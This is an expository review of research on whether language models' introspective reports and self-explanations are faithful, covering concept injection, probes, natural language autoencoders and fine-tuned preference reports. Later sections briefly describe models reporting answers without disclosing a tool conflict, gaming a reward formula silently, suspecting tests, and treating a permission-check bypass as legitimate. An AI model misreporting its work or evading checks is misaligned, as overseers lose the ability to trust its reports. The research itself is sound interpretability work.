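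Sometimes the model even guesses the name of the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open-weight models could detect an injection without reliably identifying it. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, when Lindsey injected the reverse of a concept's vector, which has no obvious meaning, the model noticed about as often as it did with ordinary injections and named things like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Macar and colleagues found that detection and identification depend on largely different mechanisms in different layers. Anyone who wants an explanation, such as a bank, has little use for a model that can tell something influenced it but then names the most familiar candidate.

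Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain its own output. Lindsey wrote "bread" into Opus 4.1's response at a point where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey repeated the conversation and injected a vector representing "bread" into the model's activations just before the word, the model said it had meant to write it. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answer must have depended on the internal state.

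The second answer was grounded but false, because Lindsey had written the word both times. The model seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by whether something related was active beforehand. This is normally good evidence, but the experiment had tampered with it. Neither grounding nor accuracy therefore guarantees the other. Injections affected this judgment most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. If so, a model that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

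There is also no good way yet to examine a single model and certify that its reports are faithful. Atkinson and colleagues studied models' reports of preferences they had acquired in training. They found internal signs that separated faithful models from unfaithful ones as groups, but caution that their method does not classify individual models.

### Injections and other unusual states

In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only the second would get the same score as one that detected the first. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they altered the prompt and left the activations alone. The altered prompt began with many statements telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything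 revolved around that concept.

When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting nothing, it reported an injection on 0% of control trials, 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. Some of the errors on gaslight trials are understandable, because the prompt had planted a thought and the model could only report it as an injection. The researchers then gave models a third option, prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

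| What the experimenters did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered correctly about 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. It answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers depended partly on the source. But after a real injection, it attributed the interference to the prompt almost as often as it answered "injection". With another wording, it did no better than chance. None of the models that had passed the simpler test could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

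Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into them. Lindsey found that those models could copy out a sentence while naming a concept injected over the same words, so they don't simply mistake injected thoughts for text. We don't know whether those models would have passed the gaslight test.

In the philosophical part of their challenge, Singh and colleagues also want evidence of second-order computation, meaning that some part of the network represents a fact about its other states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would depend causally on the internal state and might be highly accurate, but, like a smoke alarm, it would not be introspecting. On their view, even a model that passed the three-way test might be following a rule like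 this.

The gaslight result should worry even someone who only needs reliable reports and doesn't care whether the rule amounts to introspection. It suggests that the reports depended on something that merely coincided with injections in the original test, and became wrong when the two no longer occurred together.

### A reply from inside the network

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues showed three models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The models had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of each response, so the models could not use anything they had written as a clue. In trials with an injection, Qwen3 4B found the right word 54% of the time on average, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. Picking a word at random would give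 10%.

To test whether any large disturbance would produce the same reports, the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%, and the models reported an affected word no more often than when nothing was injected. A rule that responds only to the size of the activations would have responded to the random vectors too. The models also rarely reported an affected word when the researchers replaced one of the ten words in the text without injecting anything.

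The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible for these reports, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which word it named. When the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the models named the word from the router heads' injection in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the injection's location.

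Zou and colleagues therefore argue that the network processes information about the disturbance and regulates whether to report it, rather than translating the disturbance directly into an answer. They also argue that anomaly detection and introspection aren't mutually exclusive. In their view, a model that detects an anomaly in its own activations has introspective access if its report is grounded and internal.

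The reply seems to work against the crudest kind of anomaly detector, but less well against the kind that the gaslight condition suggests. A model that responded to any strong, out-of-place concept would ignore random vectors but might still react to a prompt insisting that it was obsessed with sushi. Zou and colleagues changed single words but never tried a prompt like that. Their accuracy figures also come from favourable cases, because they tested only concepts that had already proved easy to locate. The reports were also not always reliable on control trials, where nothing had happened. Llama named a word in 87% of these trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

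The result with random vectors may not hold for other models and tasks either. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The vectors were random in half of the trials. At the best setting, OLMo was right 89.6% of the time, so it must have located at least 79% of the random injections. It could not answer "none", and each injection covered a whole sentence. Perhaps a model can locate a disturbance that it would not have reported if it had a choice.

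Rubin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from OLMo's activations at the end of the prompt. It was right 99.1% of the time. A similar classifier was right 37.2% of the time on an untrained network, compared with 11.1% by chance. An untrained network can't inspect itself in any interesting sense, so some of the information needed for the task comes from the architecture alone. A model that can report where an injection happened may just be reading an obvious trace, so this ability doesn't show that it could report why it rejected a loan application.

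A model that fails to report an injection under some conditions may still succeed under others. OLMo's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected a vector of the same strength seven layers into the network instead of at the first layer. The classifier still found the right sentence 83.1% of the time.

### Reports that change for other reasons

An explanation that tracks its cause should also stay the same when the cause does not change. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they also rated how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In one condition, they had a tool that supposedly reset their internal processing to a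 neutral baseline and relieved any strain. It only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task. The fall was 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, and between 1.38 and 1.52 for the others. Models might tend to use a tool when their ratings are at a peak and about to fall anyway, so Szeider compared this tool with a neutral one that only checked the system's status. After models used the neutral tool, ratings fell by at most 0.57 points, and Claude's did not fall at all.

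The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. With the soothing description and a neutral message, ratings fell by an average of 1.29 points. Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding, and to treat any language about strain or baselines as cosmetic. The effect persisted in Gemini and Grok. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a clear result.

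The ratings did not follow the models' progress on the task. Szeider didn't measure the models' internal states, so it is harder to say whether the ratings followed those. Reading about a reset might have changed the models' activations in a way that the ratings accurately reported, just as a patient who feels less pain after taking a sugar pill may be describing the pain correctly. Szeider accepts that the experiment can't rule this out. Either way, the ratings would mislead a developer who used them to find out whether an agent was stuck.

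Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did measure internal states in *Don't Ask*. They studied eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 ten-turn conversations. For each model, they built four probes, which are directions in the activations that separate contrasting responses, such as happy-sounding and sad-sounding ones. The probes were for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 on one of these four qualities. They read the corresponding probe over the response before the question, and again just before the model answered.

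The state before the question explained little of the variation in ratings. Even among the combinations of model and probe where the two were clearly related, the earlier probe reading explained an average of only 2.0%, compared with 13.6% for the later reading. The question itself shifted the state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted it just as much.

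The ratings passed a test of grounding. When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction and kept the conversation the same, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating was often a poor measure of the state it was meant to describe. Of the four probes, the one for that state was most closely related to the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when about 8 would be expected by chance. A finer comparison did show that ratings were slightly more closely related to the matching probe than to the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating was far more closely related to the interest probe than to the wellbeing probe. A model's rating of itself was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". Larger models were no better at reporting the specific state they were asked about.

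These results limit what an injection experiment can show. A strong enough injection may change a report even if the report hardly responds to the ordinary variation a user would want to know about, or responds just as much to something else. Rubin and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Tang and colleagues that found a related problem, in which accurate reports of an internal signal relied on other signals that usually accompanied it.

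Martorell and Bianchi's probes are imperfect too. They may measure the emotion a response expresses rather than a separate state behind it, and the later reading may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. All eight models were fairly small and had to answer with a single digit, without reasoning first.

Asking a model why it rejected an application probably shifts its activations too. The model can still draw on what it stored while making the decision, so this shift doesn't necessarily spoil the explanation. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models drew on such stored information when rating themselves, but the models in the transplant experiment clearly did when naming the source of an answer. Access to an earlier state seems to depend on what the question asks for, so each kind of report needs its own test.

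## Checking explanations by examining the model's internal computation

Researchers can also try to work out how a model reached an answer and compare its explanation with what they find. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, can add 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it answers that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different method inside the network. One path estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

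The explanation is plausible because it describes the method that schools teach. The tests in earlier sections would probably have missed the error, because nobody had planted a hint and a reader who believed that the model carried the one would correctly predict its answers to other easy sums. The model may have learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and separately learned to add.

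*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method for obtaining such internal accounts. A network's own components are hard to interpret, so the researchers train substitutes that produce nearly the same outputs but have more readable parts, called features. A feature might be active when a number ends in 6, or when the text concerns Texas. For a given prompt, they trace which features contributed to which others and draw the result as an attribution graph.

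The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature and check whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts an example from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that it had used Texas as a step towards "Austin". Šekrst and Geld add that the features still belong to the substitute, so the test reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the explanation fits the substitute and not the original model.

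By inspecting a model's computation, researchers can refute an explanation that names particular steps, such as "I carried the one." Confirming an explanation is harder, because even if the network had carried the one, the model might have given the same explanation whatever method it had used. To show that an explanation is grounded, researchers have to examine the computation that produced the explanation as well as the one that produced the answer.

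### Whether the explanation uses the cause

Arshia Eftekharizadeh attempted this in *What Would Falsify It?*, using a planted cue. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, the cue increased how often models chose the expert's option by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65 for Qwen3-8B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and about 30 for Llama-3.2-1B. But when asked later in the prompt why they had chosen that option, three of the four models credited the expert on at most 1.8% of the questions.

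Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often, on 6.4% of questions, but mostly when the expert had not swayed its answer. It mentioned the expert 3.1% of the time when it had followed the cue and 16.7% of the time when it had resisted, because it sometimes said it disagreed with the expert.

An explanation that doesn't mention the expert might still use the expert's choice. Researchers usually take three signs as evidence that a computation uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh argues that each sign could appear even if the explanation didn't use the expert's choice, and pairs each with a control.

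| Sign | What looks like evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few components of the network account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for writing any fluent text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Transport | Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert chose another option |
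| Recoverability | A direction in the activations predicts which option the expert chose | The network stores this information but the explanation doesn't use it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The attribution result was too weak to interpret. On one set of questions, the most influential components had 2.4 times the effect of the random ones. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had chosen in advance, and the effect was small compared with how much it varied from question to question.

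In the transport test, activations copied from a run with the same cue moved the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale, and control activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the movement therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what the expert had said in that run.

The test of recoverability came closest to a positive result. In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had chosen (an R² of about 0.95 on questions that played no part in fitting it). Eftekharizadeh erased this direction from the model's state at the point where it was about to answer, then looked at the probabilities for the first token of the explanation. The measure was how far these moved towards what they would have been with a different cue:

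effect = movement after the erasure ÷ movement after changing the cue itself

The effect was tiny, at 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, but it was clearly above zero. It was also clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction drawn to resemble the model's usual activations, and many researchers would have stopped testing at that point.

Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels that recorded which option the expert had chosen and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This direction should have been unrelated to the expert's choice, but erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The remainder is about 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue. The control isn't perfect, because shuffling also alters which pairs of options the procedure compares, but it shows how easily the fitting procedure can produce a small, statistically solid effect.

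The edit had even less effect in the other two models in the main analysis. It had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Qwen3-8B its effect was about 0.01% of that of actually changing the cue. Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested afterwards, passed one version of the test, in which the edit set the cue's direction to its value under a different cue. But the edit along the real direction was roughly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled one, which could explain why the model passed.

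Eftekharizadeh argues that these models' explanations may still use the cue, because a failed control shows only that a particular test has not established its use. The intervention on the recovered direction changed the model's state at a single token, and the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, where the model could still draw on it directly when writing the explanation. The study also chose the layer at which the expert's choice was easiest to read, which tends to be an early one that has barely processed the words. The explanation might depend on a later layer, or on information spread over several tokens.

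Another limit of the design is that some of the explanations justified an answer the model had not given. To keep the answer constant, the prompt always stated that the model had chosen the expert's option, even when the model would have chosen something else.

Afendulev and colleagues ran a transplant experiment that worked much like the transport control, and it gave a clear positive result. But they replaced the state of the whole question and answer, and they asked about the source of an answer rather than the reason for it. Either difference could explain why their experiment found a connection and the other did not. So far, we have good evidence that some reports use what the model stored while answering, but no comparable evidence for explanations that give reasons.

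### Translating activations into English

These methods need a researcher who already has a hypothesis, such as that the expert's opinion mattered. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that suggests hypotheses in plain English. It uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one layer for one token and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error:

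error = average of ‖original activations − rebuilt activations‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report success as the share of the variance that the round trip recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

This was between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, meaning that the reconstructor's error was 60% to 80% lower with the descriptions than it would be from guessing the average every time.

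This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. So the descriptions are in good English partly because they began as another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Such guesses are close to the common-sense theorising that Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

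The method has nonetheless led researchers to causes that they later confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

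In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before the tool returned a result and then relied on its own figure. Attribution graphs supported this account. A user reading the model's response would have assumed the number came from the tool.

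Developers most want such a method for states that a model doesn't mention. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly check what the model suspected, so the researchers changed things that should affect suspicion, for example by rewriting test questions to look more like ordinary requests. The measure generally moved in the expected direction.

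Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims in the descriptions was substantial in the three Claude models and stayed roughly level as training went on. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

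Those figures cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter for judging an explanation are those about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. The verbalizer is itself a full language model, so it may infer things that the activations don't contain. It can also miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions did not show this suspicion even for tokens right next to the statement. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

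In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training continued, descriptions for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. A different training signal preserved the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in false details. A description can therefore help predict a model's behaviour even when parts of it are untrue, as can a model's own explanation.

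### Identifying a state without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score itself is the problem. They imagine a description claiming that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activations, in which case the second could be true, false or absent without affecting the score. Replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to change the rebuilt activations.

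They conclude that a good score shows a description identifies a state, but not that it correctly describes what the state does. Similarly, police can use a witness's description of a suspect's clothes to find the right person without learning from it what that person did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the score favours true claims. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. A score that measured how closely a claim relates to the text, rather than whether it is true, would show the same pattern, because true claims are usually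 the most closely related. The differences were also noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) supplies stronger evidence for the objection. In an artificial setting where the experimenters knew the truth about every activation, verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. But translation may well preserve a code that lies in what a description claims rather than in its exact wording, because a false claim is still false in French. Results from the artificial setting don't show how common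 such codes are in the Claude models.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that change a model's behaviour by editing the descriptions. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description (along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese"), had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state:

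change to the model's state = strength × (activations rebuilt from the edited description − activations rebuilt from the original)

With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

That result could simply mean that adding something related to mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, without changing any words about which number to choose. When they added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often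 than when they added a random vector.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect. They reply that the words moved the rebuilt activations to a different place, and that the model's behaviour under steering, rather than the reconstruction score, showed what the state does. They also doubt that the experiment reveals a belief, since the added vector may simply work like an instruction that even numbers bring a penalty.

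They seem to be right about the score, but their reply concedes a good deal. Someone who wants to know why the model picked an even number can ignore the score and rely on the steering, which supports the claim that information about the reward influenced the choice. Whether to call that information a belief matters less here than it would to someone asking whether the model was trying to please a grader.

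But the steering evidence has weaknesses too. The random vector is the kind of control that proved too lenient in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. A stricter control would be an equally large edit to an unrelated part of the same description. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In the rhyming experiment, replacing the model's activations outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

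Šekrst and Geld recommend much the same procedure. They want descriptions to separate what identifies a state from claims about what the state does. A researcher would then edit each claim about what the state does. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the reconstruction score would not support the claim, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction changed, the researcher could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaved as the claim implied.

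This is harder to apply to suspicion of being tested, because nobody knows the truth and different states would have similar effects. A state that represented "this prompt looks artificial" would also change if the wording became more realistic, just as suspicion would. The experiments on such suspicion show that something in the network distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the verbalizer has described it correctly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses an easier problem by testing for facts that researchers can verify independently, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. Success would show that the activations contained the information, but not that the model had used it.

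### Whether inspection helps predict behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested several inspection tools to see whether someone who could read a model's activations would predict its behaviour better than someone who could read only the conversation. They needed many behaviours with known causes for the test, so they built an automated system called CHIVE to find them.

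CHIVE first collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another language model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. To investigate the cause, it edits the prompt, usually 5 to 15 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

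In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

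Because many of CHIVE's written explanations probably contain errors or leave something out, the researchers used only the measured results to make claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were still plausible, since the investigator had thought each of them worth testing.

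Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how likely each claim was to be true. In one condition it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the others it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- **Activation oracles** are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Natural language autoencoders** supply the descriptions discussed above.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break activations down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

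None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, they changed the area under the curve by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and how much use Opus could make of it. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to find better instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

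Opus did pay attention to the tools. In the randomNum case, the autoencoder's description of the model as probably generating a number between min and max helped Opus see that the names had caused the behaviour. But in other cases the tools missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but Opus could usually see these in the conversation anyway, and the descriptions hardly ever connected them. Among the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

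This is a serious problem for checking a model's explanations with these tools, because an explanation is a claim about what caused what. If a bank's model gives low income as its reason for rejecting an applicant, a description of its activations may well mention income, since income is on the form. That would not show whether income caused the rejection.

The same tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a secret and an investigator tries to discover it. Anthropic reports that investigators without access to a model's training data identified its hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them. Karvonen and colleagues think that an implanted secret is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept absent from the conversation. The causes of ordinary behaviour, by contrast, are usually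 already in the prompt.

They also question how useful the tools are for finding causes that nobody would have thought of. They gave two older Claude models descriptions of the behaviours from four case studies in the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the replies in Russian and the rigged tool, and asked the models to guess the causes. In every case, the cause that the autoencoder had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, choosing between plausible causes seems to be harder than thinking of them, and the tools did not help with that choice.

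The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic and helped to develop natural language autoencoders, give three reasons not to dismiss the tools. First, CHIVE can only study causes that can be tested by editing the prompt, and anyone who can run that test doesn't need a tool to predict its result. Inspection is most valuable when no such edit is available, such as when a developer wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested. Second, CHIVE's behaviours were mostly simple, like coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly. Third, the predictors were allowed to read the activations but not to steer the model, because steering would have come too close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict.

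These are fair reasons to think the tools might do better elsewhere, but they aren't evidence that they do, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's safety reports sometimes use the tools to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. That is again a causal claim, and the researchers advise treating it as only suggestive until someone tests it by changing the prompt or the activations.

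## Training models to give explanations that follow their behaviour

If a model's explanations don't depend on what caused its answers, developers could try to create that dependence through training. The most obvious method, showing the model many good explanations and rewarding it for writing similar ones, may not achieve this. If the bank trains its model on a thousand approved rejection letters, nearly all of which cite income, the model may learn to write "low income" under every rejection, as explainer A does, and it would still score well on similar letters. A more informative test is to change what the model does and see whether its explanations change too.

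### Reporting weights that nobody stated

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models new behaviour to explain. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (that is, trained them further on a small set of examples), to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character chose whichever option scored higher:

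score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

The models received 50 choices by each character but never the weights. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, the condos he picked were their only evidence that he liked low ceilings.

The researchers then had the models make new choices and inferred from these how heavily each model weighted each attribute. The inferred weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute, and these reports correlated with the inferred weights at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

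The design rules out several shortcuts. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and as likely to favour small condos as large ones. They could not have memorised a statement of the weights, because the training examples contained none. They also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. The original models, when asked the same questions, gave reports that were almost unrelated to the new weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

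Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Memorising the correct reports would not have produced this improvement, because each character had different weights.

The improvement also carried over to preferences the models already had. For 100 new characters, whose choices the researchers had not trained, the correlation between reported and inferred weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is closer to what a bank needs, but the evidence is weaker. Any capable model might again use common sense to guess the answers, such as what Jean Valjean looks for in a breakfast cereal, and the main comparison was with the same models' earlier reports rather than with another model's guesses. Some of the gain may also have come from learning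 how to use the scale from −100 to 100.

Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. They point out that training a model to choose by certain weights might also have made it more likely to state those weights, without any introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of such a side effect. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to start its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. Afterwards it was better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training had included no such questions.

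A second limitation, as Singh and colleagues note, is that experiments like Plunkett's probe stable traits rather than the computation behind any single answer. A bank's model might correctly report that it usually gives postcode a small weight but be unable to report whether postcode decided a particular application.

### Acting on a preference before being able to report it

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on models whose internals they could examine, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained the models on choices but never on reports. They use "faithfulness" to mean only accuracy, which they measure as the correlation between the weights a model reports and the weights inferred from its choices.

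Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, also came to report its new preferences accurately. Two saved copies of the model show that this happened late in training.

| | Earlier copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of choices with the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reports with choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The two copies made choices of fairly similar quality, so testing only their decisions would have given little reason to expect such different reports. Some smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, gave reports that were less accurate than guessing and tended to be the opposite of what the models did. The researchers cannot yet explain this.

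To find out what had changed in the large model, the researchers removed the newly trained weights layer by layer. The later copy depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than the earlier copy did. They suggest that a model can report a preference once it stores the preference early enough for its existing mechanisms for verbalising information to use it. In a further experiment that supports this, a model with 14 billion parameters could not report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help.

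The researchers also looked for evidence of grounding. If the same internal parts produce both the decision and the report, the report is more likely to depend on what drove the decision. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned one new character's choices from the same data, but one started from the earlier copy and reported inaccurately, while the other started from the later copy and reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to its decisions (a list of numbers, D) and to its reports (a second list, R), and compared the lists:

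similarity = (D · R) ÷ (‖D‖ × ‖R‖)

The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. In both groups, reports relied most on parts around layer 38. Decisions also relied most on parts around layer 38 in the accurate models, but on parts around layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

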